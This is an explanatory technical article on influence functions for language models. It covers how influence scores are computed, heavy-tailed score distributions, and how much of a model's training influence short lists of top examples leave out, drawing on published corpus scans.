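# Heavy-tailed influence in language models and what lists of top training examples leave out

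## What an influence score measures and how a list of top examples is made

Training data attribution is the study of how much individual training examples contributed to a machine learning model's output. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters to make the model better at predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). An attribution method scores training examples by their contribution to a chosen output. Influence functions are among the most widely studied of these methods. Hampel developed them in robust statistics in 1974, Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

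Researchers usually present the result as a top list, meaning the few training sequences that score highest for one output. A top list is easy to read and often striking, but it may leave out millions of scored sequences, which together can matter far more than the ones listed.

### The counterfactual and the formula

The query to be explained consists of a prompt and a completion. An influence function estimates how the probability of the completion, given the prompt, would change if one more copy of a given sequence were added to the training data.

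The direct way to find out is a retraining test, in which researchers remove, add or rewrite training examples, train the model again and measure the change in behaviour. This is slow even on a modest scale. The validation by retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models generalise grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly eight months on a single GPU. Retraining separately for each of several million candidate sequences is infeasible.

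Influence functions put a calculation on the finished model in place of the new run. Give the extra sequence z a small weight in the training objective, work out how fast the parameters shift as that weight grows from zero, and carry the shift through to the log-probability of the completion. In a corpus of N sequences, one added copy has weight 1/N. For large language models the estimate is

score(z) ≈ −(1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

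Here θ is the model's parameters and f(θ) is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the training gradient, the direction in which the model's loss (its prediction error) on z rises fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters the opposite way. The first factor, ∇f(θ), is the query gradient, the direction in which the completion's log-probability rises fastest. The score is positive if a step that improves the model on z also points along the query gradient.

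The middle factor accounts for the rest of the training data. G is a curvature matrix, which measures how sharply the loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move in each direction. Its inverse shrinks movement along sharply curved directions, where a change would greatly raise the loss on other training data, and enlarges it along flat ones. The small damping term λI keeps the inverse well defined. When Grosse and colleagues left out the curvature and ranked sequences for an 810-million-parameter model by the plain dot product of the two gradients, the top results had no noticeable relationship to the query.

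### Reading the number

A score is a change in the natural logarithm of the completion's probability, so a score of s multiplies the probability by e^s. A score of 1 multiplies it by about 2.72, a score of 0.1 raises it by about 10.5 percent, and a score of 0.01 raises it by about 1 percent. These changes are relative, so a score of 0.1 raises a probability of one in a million to 1.105 in a million.

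A negative score means that the extra copy would make the completion less likely. At a score of −0.1, the completion's probability falls by about 9.5 percent. Because the estimate is linear, removing a sequence changes the log-probability by the same amount as adding it, but in the opposite direction. Some papers call positive and negative examples "helpful" and "harmful", referring only to the direction of the effect. Grosse and colleagues looked only for positively influential sequences. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked documents from most positive to most negative and examined both ends.

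Some published scores use a different scale. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the information content of the completion, which is minus the log of its probability, to compare long answers with short ones. A completion with probability e⁻⁵⁰ has an information content of 50 nats (the natural-log counterpart of bits), so a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.002 per nat. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check first whether the scores were divided this way.

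### What the estimate leaves approximate

A full curvature matrix for 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats the layers of the network as independent. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates from data how strong the curvature is along each resulting direction. They also counted only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron blocks, which make up most of the model, and held the attention parameters fixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses EK-FAC as a practical compromise between computation and accuracy. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports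 running several attribution methods on larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters.

The other approximation arises because the classical derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Large networks have many equally good settings, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. In that situation, the formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the final parameters would change if the loss on z were lowered a little, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving the parameters. Because this function describes how the finished model would respond to z, rather than how training would have gone with z in the corpus from the beginning, the estimate can miss a sequence that mattered because it helped some internal mechanism to form early on.

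Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the proximal Bregman response function and found good agreement, comparable to that of a much slower standard method. They did not test how well that function tracks real training. A high score therefore suggests that a training example affected the model's behavior, but a retraining test is needed to establish that it did.

### From a corpus to a top list

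Researchers have to choose the queries. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from conversations with an AI assistant, then computed influence scores using pretrained models smaller than the one that had written the answers. Ruis and colleagues used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model, which was about as many query gradients as would fit in memory.

Researchers must also choose which quantity an influence score should explain. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that exhibit a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions would find those sentences. They ranked training data both by its influence on a correct sentence alone and by how much that influence exceeded its influence on a near-identical incorrect sentence. The two rankings agreed closely for some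 patterns. For reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, only the comparison with the incorrect sentence identified the relevant data well.

The attribution method is also a choice. In the same experiments, K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on grammar, while TrackStar did best on facts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone acting in bad faith could select whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

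Researchers next choose which sequences to score, because computing a gradient for every sequence in the corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model. The part they score is called the scan. One shortcut is to filter by word overlap. Grosse and colleagues selected 10,000 candidates with TF-IDF, a search technique that favours documents sharing rare words with the query. They warn that this biases the results by excluding passages related to the query in meaning but not in wording. For most of their work they instead scored at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, sharing the computation among many queries. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents of the same length, a length they chose partly because people find longer passages hard to interpret. A sequence outside the scan cannot reach the list however influential it was, and Grosse and colleagues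 think they probably missed some that were more influential than those they printed.

The ranking depends on whether the scores are normalised. Without normalisation, some sequences rank near the top for almost any query because their gradients are unusually large. Ruis and colleagues divided each document's score by the size of its gradient before reading the top documents. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised too, which turns the score into a measure of similarity that is no longer in units of log-probability. Normalising also changed which sentences ranked highest. In their factual test on a Wikipedia-trained model, 22 percent of the top-ten sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as a place and a date. They attribute this to the extra weight that normalising gives to a single mention in a very short text.

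The researcher then removes some results. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so they set a threshold for this concentration and marked sequences above it as spurious. They do not know whether such sequences are errors of the algorithm or real influence. Because the filter was chosen to remove results that looked irrelevant, it makes the remaining list look more relevant.

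To fit the remaining sequences on a page, the researcher decides how many to keep and crops them. The researcher may also highlight some words, and sometimes shows a lower-ranked sequence because it illustrates a point better. A more cautious display would mix in random or low-ranked sequences as decoys, to test whether readers can tell them from the top-ranked ones. Each of these steps has a defensible reason, usually cost or legibility, but readers of the finished list cannot undo any of them.

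### How a few can stand out while most influence lies elsewhere

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential. A power law is a heavy tail with a simple rule: the chance that a score exceeds x falls as x to the power of −a, where a is the tail exponent. (Papers that quote the exponent of the probability density report a + 1.)

In an invented example, a scan contains one million sequences with positive scores, and the sequence at rank r scores 0.1 divided by the square root of r. This is a power law with a = 2, so a threshold ten times lower includes a hundred times as many sequences.

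| Rank | Score | Rise in the completion's probability | Share of positive mass from rank 1 to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 100% |

Influence mass is the sum of scores over a set of sequences, and positive mass counts only the scores above zero. The top sequence here scores about 700 times the median. If the scores followed an exponential distribution with the same median, the largest of the million would typically be only about 20 times the median, so the first few entries do stand out. However, the top ten sequences hold only 0.25 percent of the positive mass, because the small scores of the other 999,990 add up. The top share is the fraction of positive mass held by a given percentage of the highest-scoring sequences. For the top 1 percent, it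 is 9.9 percent.

The positive mass in this example is about 200, but this does not represent a real change in log-probability. An actual scan also has negative scores, so the net mass, which includes them, can be much smaller. An estimate made for one extra copy also does not hold for a million changes made at once.

Real scans vary by query, and the ones Grosse and colleagues measured were more concentrated than this example. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of that work, reports that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence, but that the influence is "still diffuse". Influence is diffuse when it is spread over so many sequences that no single one matters much. Both descriptions can be true because a small fraction of a large scan is still many sequences. For example, 1 percent of a 10-million-sequence scan is 100,000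 sequences, and a top list shows perhaps ten.

How much a list of ten omits depends on the shape of the distribution, which researchers can work out in theory and measure in practice. Separately, the ten passages may mislead by suggesting an explanation that the scores do not establish. If they do, researchers need to report something else, either instead of the list or alongside it.

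## Theory: how much of the total influence a short list can hold

If the scores in a scan follow a power law, the tail exponent a alone determines what share of the positive mass any top fraction of sequences holds. This makes a power law the natural starting point, even though real scans depart from it. We set aside negative scores for now.

### The top share of a power law

Suppose every score in a scan is at least m, and the chance that a score exceeds x is (m/x)^a. The sequences in the top fraction p are those scoring above some threshold h, where (m/h)^a = p. Solving for the threshold gives

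h = m · p^(−1/a)

To find the mass above h, multiply each score x by its probability density, a·m^a·x^(−a−1), and integrate from h upwards. Per scanned sequence, the result is

mass above h = a/(a − 1) · m^a · h^(1−a)

This integral is finite only when a is above 1. Putting m in place of h gives the total mass, a/(a − 1) · m. Dividing the mass above h by the total leaves

top share = (h/m)^(1−a) = p^(1−1/a)

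Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give the formula in this form. With a = 2, the top 1 percent hold the square root of 0.01, or 10 percent, of the total, which is close to the 9.9 percent in the invented example of a million sequences. Their share is little more than 1 percent when a is very large and rises to nearly 100 percent as a falls towards 1. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives an a of about 1.16 for the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth.

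A plot of the top share against p is a form of the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally wealth is distributed. The usual version adds up values from the smallest to the largest. Bertoli-Barsotti, Gagolewski and colleagues (2024) construct it this way for a finite list of positive numbers in *Gini-stable Lorenz curves and their relation to the generalised Pareto distribution*. Brauer and Wüthrich (2025) start with the largest in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, which gives a mirrored curve, the version that suits a top list. If all scores were equal, the mirrored curve would be the diagonal. The further it bows above the diagonal, the more concentrated the mass.

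On ordinary axes, the curve is nearly useless for judging a list of ten, because ten sequences out of 10 million sit at p = 0.000001, too close to the left edge of the plot to distinguish from it. Logarithmic axes separate that point from the edge, and they turn a power law's curve into a straight line with slope 1 − 1/a.

For a scan of 10 million sequences, the formula gives the shares in the two middle columns below.

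| Tail exponent a | Share of the top 1 percent (100,000 sequences) | Share of the top ten | Share of the top ten if scores fall evenly by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 28% | 8.6% |
| 1.28 | 37% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 1.57 | 19% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The last column differs because the formula describes the distribution the scores come from, including scores too large to appear in most scans. At a = 1.1, scores above the level that only one sequence in 10 million exceeds hold 23 percent of the mass. A scan whose score at rank r is exactly proportional to r^(−1/a), like the invented example, has no scores above that level, and its top ten hold 8.6 percent instead of 28 percent. Random scans vary around such figures, and they vary widely at a = 1.1.

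A list of ten can hold a sizeable part of the positive mass only if a is close to 1. Even at 1.1 the list leaves out well over half, and at 1.57 it leaves out more than 99 percent, although the top 1 percent of examples still hold nineteen times their proportional share.

### When only the tail is a power law

All of these figures assume that the power law holds from the smallest positive score to the largest. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* points out that few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range. The usual claim is only that the tail does. Grosse and colleagues fitted their power laws to the top 500 scores from scans of about 5 million sequences. Those scores make up 0.01 percent of the scan, and the fit does not constrain the shape of the other 99.99 percent.

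If the tail fit of a = 1.28 holds for the top 500, the top ten hold about 42 percent of the mass of those 500. To calculate the top ten's share of the whole scan, we also need to know what share the 500 hold. The top ten would hold 0.9 percent of the total if the 500 held 2 percent, and 13 percent if the 500 held 30 percent. If the whole scan followed the same power law, the 500 would hold 13 percent and the top ten 5.7 percent, but the tail fit gives no reason to prefer that case.

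Taleb and Douady give the general formula. Write the tail as a chance (λ/x)^a of exceeding x, where λ sets its scale. Then, for any p that lies inside the tail,

top share = a/(a − 1) · λ/(mean score) · p^(1−1/a)

The mean here includes every score counted, even the very small ones. To work out a top share from a published exponent, readers also need the mean or the total mass.

### Two conventions for the exponent

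The exponent a describes the survival function, which is the probability that a score exceeds x. Many papers instead report the exponent of the density, which is a + 1. Both are often called α, so a reported exponent of 2.1 can mean a = 2.1 or a = 1.1.

Grosse and colleagues use both conventions within a page. Their printed formula for the cumulative distribution makes α the survival exponent, but their text states that the nth moment (the average of the nth power of the score) is infinite when α is less than n + 1. That is the rule for the density exponent, as *Complex systems approach to natural language* gives it. They use this rule to conclude that three of their queries, with exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57, have an infinite standard deviation. Under the printed formula, all three standard deviations would be finite.

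The density reading is more likely the intended one. The remark about moments supports it, as does the printed formula's condition that α exceed 1, which is necessary for a density exponent but not for a survival exponent. Grosse and colleagues also took their test of fit from work that uses the density convention throughout. On this reading, the three values of a are 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57, as worked through above.

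The choice greatly affects estimates of a top share. The table again assumes 10 million sequences and a power law over the whole range.

| Printed exponent | Top 1 percent, if it is the density exponent | Top 1 percent, if it is the survival exponent | Top ten, if density | Top ten, if survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 66% | 9% | 28% | 0.07% |
| 2.28 | 37% | 7.5% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 2.57 | 19% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

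Misreading the exponent of 2.1 changes the share of the top ten by a factor of about 400. A plot of the survival function on logarithmic axes shows which reading is correct, because the slope of the line is −a. When the threshold rises tenfold, the number of sequences above it falls by a factor of about 13 if a is 1.1 and about 126 if a is 2.1.

### Infinite variance and slow averages

The nth moment of a power law is finite only when n is less than a. The variance is therefore infinite when a is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when a is 1 or less.

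Any actual scan has a finite number of scores, so their variance is finite. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the mean to explain what an infinite value implies in practice. Most samples give a moderate value, but occasionally a sample includes a single huge observation and gives an enormous one, so the value from one sample is a poor guide to the value from the next.

In a scan of n sequences, the largest score grows roughly as n^(1/a), while the total grows as n. When a is between 1 and 2, the largest score's share of the total therefore shrinks roughly as n^(1/a − 1), and the typical error in the average shrinks at the same rate. Halving that error takes four times as many sequences when the variance is finite, about 7 times as many at a = 1.57, about 24 times at 1.28, and about 2,000 times at 1.1. A top share also settles slowly, because it is the sum of the largest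 scores divided by the total.

A completion's probability cannot exceed 1, so no training sequence can actually raise the completion's log-probability by more than its information content. A power law for true effects must therefore have an upper limit, which makes its moments finite. But if that limit is far above the scores that scans usually find, averages behave in practice as if the limit didn't exist.

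### Why measured top shares come out too low

The measured top share is erratic, and Taleb and Douady proved that its average is also below the true share at every sample size. They then simulated samples from a power law with a = 1.1, for which the true share of the top 1 percent is 65.8 percent.

| Sample size | Average measured share of the top 1 percent | Standard deviation between samples (percentage points) |
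|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% | 16.0 |
| 100,000 | 53.9% | 9.3 |
| 10 million | 59.2% | 6.0 |
| 100 million | 60.7% | 4.6 |

Even with 100 million observations, the estimate is about five points too low. The bias shrinks quickly as a moves away from 1, and Taleb and Douady describe it as weak near 2. It therefore matters most for queries whose influence is most concentrated.

The sample share is too low on average because most samples miss the very largest scores. When a sample does include one, that score adds to both the top mass and the total, so the share can rise only towards 100 percent, however large the score is. These occasional high shares are too small to make up for the many low ones.

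Taleb and Douady show that averaging the top shares of several sub-samples gives, on average, a lower figure than measuring the top share of the pooled sample. Averaging the results of ten small scans therefore will not remove the bias; the scores have to be pooled first. Scans of different sizes are also hard to compare, because the larger one tends to look more concentrated even when the model and query are the same.

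Sampling bias arises when researchers use the sequences they scored to estimate concentration in the whole corpus, most of which they did not score. For example, they may find that the top 1 percent of scored sequences hold 40 percent of the positive mass of those sequences. That figure is unbiased as a description of the scored sequences, but biased as an estimate for the corpus. The proof also assumes independent observations, an assumption that fails for a web corpus full of near-duplicates.

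Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the exponent a first and calculating the share from it. This avoids the ceiling effect but introduces another error, because the share is a convex function of a, meaning it rises more when a falls than it drops when a grows by the same amount. Suppose a is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. The top 1 percent then holds either 46 or 13 percent of the total, which averages 30 percent, but the formula gives only 22 percent for the average exponent of 1.5.

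Sampling error in the exponent also matters. A fit to 500 tail scores has a standard error of about a/√500, or 0.06 at a = 1.28. Within one standard error of that estimate, the share of the top 1 percent ranges from 31 to 44 percent and that of the top ten examples from 3 to 8 percent, if the power law holds throughout.

### How to test for a power law

All of this assumes that the tail is a power law. A straight line on a log-log plot is the traditional evidence for one, but it is weak. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve), and all three samples looked roughly straight on such a plot. Fitting a line to the plot is also a poor way to estimate the exponent. On 10,000 artificial values with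 a true density exponent of 2.5, straight-line fits to two kinds of histogram gave 1.39 and 1.19. Maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed values most probable, gave 2.50.

Their alternative has three stages:

1. Choose the cut-off above which the power law is supposed to hold, and fit the exponent to the values above it by maximum likelihood. The best cut-off is the one that brings the fitted curve closest to the data, measured by the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance).
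2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one afresh, and record how far each lies from its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data. Clauset and colleagues rule out the power law if this is 0.1 or less.
3. Compare the power law with rival distributions by a likelihood ratio test, which asks which of two candidates makes the data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

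A high p-value here means only that the data do not contradict a power law. Another distribution may fit as well or better, and a small sample will pass almost whatever distribution it came from. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of about 100 values from the exponential and the log-normal both passed on average. Only values above the cut-off count toward the sample size, so a fit to 500 tail scores has the testing power of 500 observations, even if the scan covered 5 million.

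Large data sets create the opposite difficulty because they invariably make departures from such laws statistically significant, as Altmann (2024) observes in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*. A rejection may therefore reflect a deviation too small to matter. Altmann attributes the long disputes over these laws mainly to differences in method and interpretation, and much less to new empirical findings.

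Of the alternatives to a power law, the log-normal is the hardest to rule out. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, but the researchers judged only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, to have good support for a power law and no plausible alternative. They could rule out the log-normal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads, which also failed the power-law test. The best-known study of influence scores, by Grosse and colleagues, compared the power law with six other families, including the exponential and the Weibull, but not with the log-normal.

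A short list holds much less of the total influence under a log-normal than under a power law, even when the two curves agree on the top 1 percent. Brauer and Wüthrich give the share held by the top fraction p of a log-normal as 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and σ is the spread of the logarithms. With σ = 1.98, the top 1 percent holds 37 percent of the total, the same as under a power law with a = 1.28. But the top ten of 10 million sequences hold 0.28 percent under the log-normal and 4.9 percent under the power law, about 17 times as much. The log-normal also has finite variance, so the claim that a query's influence scores have infinite variance depends on which curve the researcher chose.

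Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what they claim. They can compute a Lorenz curve directly from a scan's scores without choosing a distribution. Clauset and colleagues say that for some purposes it is enough to know that a tail is heavy. Researchers need a fitted curve when they extrapolate, for instance to predict how many highly influential sequences lie in the part of the corpus they did not score. Curves that agree on the observed range can then give very different predictions.

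### Scores of both signs

The Lorenz curve and the top-share formula require values of zero or more. Wealth and city sizes mostly meet this requirement, but influence scores can be negative. The simplest remedy is to drop the negative scores and report shares of the sum of the positive scores, as Grosse and colleagues did. The alternative is to divide by the net sum of all scores, which can give a very different answer.

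If a scan has a positive mass of 10 and the top ten sequences contribute 0.5, they hold 5 percent of the positive mass whatever the negative scores are. Their share of the net mass, however, depends entirely on the negative scores.

| Sum of the negative scores | Net mass | Top ten as a share of net mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| −5 | 5 | 10% |
| −9.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| −9.8 | 0.2 | 250% |
| −10.2 | −0.2 | −250% |

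A share of 250 percent is arithmetically correct, but it can't be read as a fraction of a whole. It means that the top ten scores sum to two and a half times the net mass of the entire scan, because the remaining scores have a negative sum. When the net mass is close to zero, a slight change in the negative scores can also flip the share from a large positive number to a large negative one, as in the last two rows.

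The share of positive mass is more stable, but it can make influence look misleadingly diffuse. Suppose 10 million sequences each score either 0.00001 or −0.00001, independently and with equal probability, and ten more score 0.1 each. The small positive scores add up to about 50, so the ten hold about 2 percent of the positive mass. But the small scores nearly cancel, leaving a net sum that is typically within about 0.03 of zero. The ten sum to 1, so they account for about 97 to 103 percent of the net mass.

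Grosse and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They write that if part of the distribution behaves like a random walk, counting only positive scores overstates that part's influence, and that they know of no good way to correct for this. They suspect that their figures understate how concentrated influence is. Errors in the estimated scores would have a similar effect, because near-zero scores that are pushed up add to the positive total, while those pushed below zero are left out.

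The net share may not be the right one. If the small scores are mostly noise, the ten large ones better explain what changed the completion's probability. If the small scores are real, the probability reflects a balance between two large sets of text with opposing effects, and removing 100,000 of the small positive sequences, whose scores also sum to 1, could change it as much as removing the ten large ones. We cannot tell which case holds from the scores alone, and individual scores may not add up to the effect of changing many sequences at once. In both cases, interpreting the share requires the sum of the negative scores, which a list of top positive examples does not show.

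## Corpus scans: what influence distributions have been measured

Few researchers have published the figures needed to work out how much influence a top list omits. Grosse and colleagues were the first to do so for large language models, in August 2023, using four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision transformers with 300 million parameters.

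### Eight queries on a 52-billion-parameter model

To measure the tail, Grosse's team scored more than 5 million unfiltered training sequences of 512 tokens each against eight queries on the largest model, then fitted curves to the top 500 scores for each query. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said the team had not known whether a few examples would dominate, as they would if the model had memorised its answer, or every example would contribute a little, and that the result was "kind of in between".

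Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries. Sequences can score above 1 with smaller models. For four other queries, Grosse and colleagues printed a highly ranked sequence and its score for both the smallest and the largest model.

| Query | 810-million model | 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberately false answer about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
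| An assistant refusing to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| A word problem about selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| A sentence on how economists measure inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |

A passage about the rock band Nickelback, which the false answer mentions, scored 2.570, enough to multiply the completion's probability by about 13. For the word problem, the researchers skipped five higher-ranked sequences from the small model because they only repeated tokens such as "rlca" and "add". One of these sequences scored 1.089.

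### How well a power law fits the tail

The power law fitted best for most of the eight queries. The published density exponents are 2.1 for a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for one about shutting down an AI assistant, and 2.57 for one about water, which give tail exponents a of 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57. The other five queries typically have an infinite third or fourth moment, which puts a at roughly 2 to 4. The three queries with published exponents therefore have the heaviest tails of the eight. If a power law with a = 3 held over a whole scan of 10 million sequences, the top ten would account for 0.01 percent of the positive mass.

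Grosse and colleagues also tested each fit with the procedure of Clauset and colleagues, which rules out a power law when the p-value is 0.1 or less.

| Query | p-value | Density exponent, where published | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| shutdown | 0.92 | 2.28 | plausible |
| bullet | 0.69 | | plausible |
| paperclips_large | 0.60 | 2.1 | plausible |
| rot23 | 0.58 | | plausible |
| paperclips | 0.43 | | plausible |
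| superintelligent | 0.10 | | at the threshold |
| objective | 0.01 | | rejected |
| water | 0.01 | 2.57 | rejected |

According to the main text, the test did not reject the power law, but the appendix lists two rejections. If all eight tails followed power laws and the tests were independent, two p-values this low would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One of the rejections is for the query "water", so its exponent of 2.57 and the infinite standard deviation inferred from it come from a fit that failed the test. The p-value for "superintelligent" could fall on either side of the threshold, because 0.096 and 0.104 both round to 0.10.

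For the queries that passed, a power law is plausible, but it was not compared with the log-normal, the most serious alternative.

### What the top 1 percent holds

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query, and the other 99 percent accounted for the remaining 48 to 88 percent. This is the most useful figure for judging a top list. It was measured from the whole scan and requires no fitted curve.

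Some concentration would appear even without a heavy tail. If scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top 1 percent of the scan would hold 6.7 percent of the positive mass, and with exponential tails on both sides it would hold 9.8 percent. The least concentrated query, at 12 percent, is only slightly above the exponential figure, while the most concentrated is far above it.

The table below gives two extrapolations of each measured share to the top ten, assuming a scan of 10 million sequences, half with positive scores.

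| Measured share of the top 1 percent | Top ten, if the positive scores follow a power law | Top ten, if they follow a log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| 52% | 11% | 0.6% |

In the most favourable case, a list of ten leaves out 89 percent of the positive mass, and in the other three it leaves out more than 99 percent. The published figures cannot narrow this range further because they omit the top ten's share, which anyone with the scores could compute in seconds.

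All these shares count only positive scores, so small random scores would inflate the diffuse share, as Grosse and colleagues warn. If the scores were pure noise following a bell curve, more than 90 percent of the total positive score would fall outside the top 1 percent of sequences. A large diffuse share is therefore weak evidence that many sequences really matter.

### The argument from information content

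Grosse and colleagues' second argument for diffuse influence is that the completions they studied carry much more than 1 nat of information, but no sequence contributes as much as 1 nat. They conclude, without needing to add up small scores, that the model learned these responses from many training examples together. For a 50-nat completion, a sequence scoring 0.1 would supply 1/500 of the total, and scores that high are rare.

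Information content is a conservative measure to compare influence scores against, because it captures how surprising the completion still is to the trained model, while the amount learned is the improvement over an untrained one. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens assigns each token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, or 10.8 nats of surprise. If training reduces this to 1 nat per token, a 50-token completion reflects about 490 nats of learning, and a single score of 0.1 is a smaller fraction of that than of the 50 nats that remain.

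Two objections are more serious. The first is that repetition could make influence look diffuse across sequences even though it came from a single text. A score estimates the effect of one more copy on a finished model. If a passage already appears a thousand times in the corpus, the model may have learned nearly all it can from it, and each copy will have a small score. The researchers saw varied text in their lists, which counts against this explanation for the queries they examined, but a distribution of scores cannot rule it out.

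The second objection is that most of a completion's information lies in its exact wording, while researchers usually care about something narrower, such as whether the model agreed or refused. That choice may involve only a nat or two. A sequence scoring 0.5 is minor compared with 50 nats of wording, but it could matter a good deal if its effect fell entirely on the choice. The argument shows that no single scanned sequence taught the model the whole text, but a few of them could still have changed whether it agreed or refused.

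### Factual and reasoning questions compared

In November 2024, Ruis and colleagues published a second large scan, which used the influence distribution to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, Command R 7B and 35B, using 40 questions of each kind per model. The reasoning questions covered slopes of lines for both models, two-step arithmetic for the 7B model and linear equations for the 35B model. They also used 20 control questions per model that looked similar but required neither recall nor reasoning.

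Their main method used every score instead of the top few. If a model has learned a general procedure for finding a slope, the documents that taught it should help with every slope question, whatever the numbers. The 5 million scores for one slope question should then correlate with the scores for another. The researchers calculated this correlation for every pair of questions. For each group of questions, they counted how many pairs within the group had a higher correlation than any pair with one question inside the group and one outside it.

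| Model and type of question | Pairs above the benchmark | Highest correlation in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| 7B, arithmetic | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| 7B, factual | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| 35B, factual | 0 of 780 | |

Influence scores for different factual questions were barely correlated, averaging 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. Shared formatting explains part of the correlation between reasoning questions. Two slope questions with the same answer but different line breaks correlated at only 0.55, while another pair with different numbers but an identical layout correlated at 0.89. Ruis and colleagues attribute the correlations for linear equations mainly to such superficial similarities.

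The correlation of 0.9 across 5 million documents reflects a broad part of the ranking that no list of top documents would show. Pearson's correlation gives extra weight to extreme scores, but the tails found here are too light for ten documents to produce a value that high.

They also used the deeper ranking to count the influential documents from each source, in groups ranging from 50 to 500,000 documents. For reasoning questions, StackExchange supplied about ten times as many of the top-ranked documents as its share of the corpus would predict.

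### Less influence per document, but a larger share at the top

Ruis and colleagues next asked how much individual documents mattered. They divided each document's score by the completion's information content, then added up the results from the top of the positive ranking downwards. At every depth, most factual questions had higher totals than the reasoning questions, though a few had lower ones. Totals also varied more among factual questions, and both differences were larger in the 35B model. The results are published as overlapping curves, which show that totals were usually much lower for reasoning questions but don't give a single ratio.

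The researchers conclude that the models rely less on each document when reasoning. The contents of the top documents support this. For the 7B model, the top 500 included the answer to 55 percent of factual questions and 7.4 percent of reasoning questions. For the 35B model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. However, a search of a random subset of the scan found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500.

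For the 35B model, however, the top of the ranking held a slightly larger share of the positive mass for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Both results can hold because a reasoning question can have low scores throughout that drop quickly down the ranking, while a factual question has higher scores and many more useful documents further down. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. Because the size of the scores and their spread can differ in this way, calling influence "diffuse" is ambiguous unless the writer also gives the size.

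The evidence on shares comes from straight lines fitted to the logarithm of score against the logarithm of rank for the top 500 documents. The slope of each line is −1/a, where a is the tail exponent.

| Model and answers | Reasoning: slope | Reasoning: a | Factual: slope | Factual: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | −0.36 | 2.8 | −0.34 | 2.9 |
| 7B, incorrect | −0.33 | 3.0 | −0.34 | 2.9 |
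| 35B, correct | −0.36 | 2.8 | −0.32 | 3.1 |
| 35B, incorrect | −0.38 | 2.6 | −0.34 | 2.9 |

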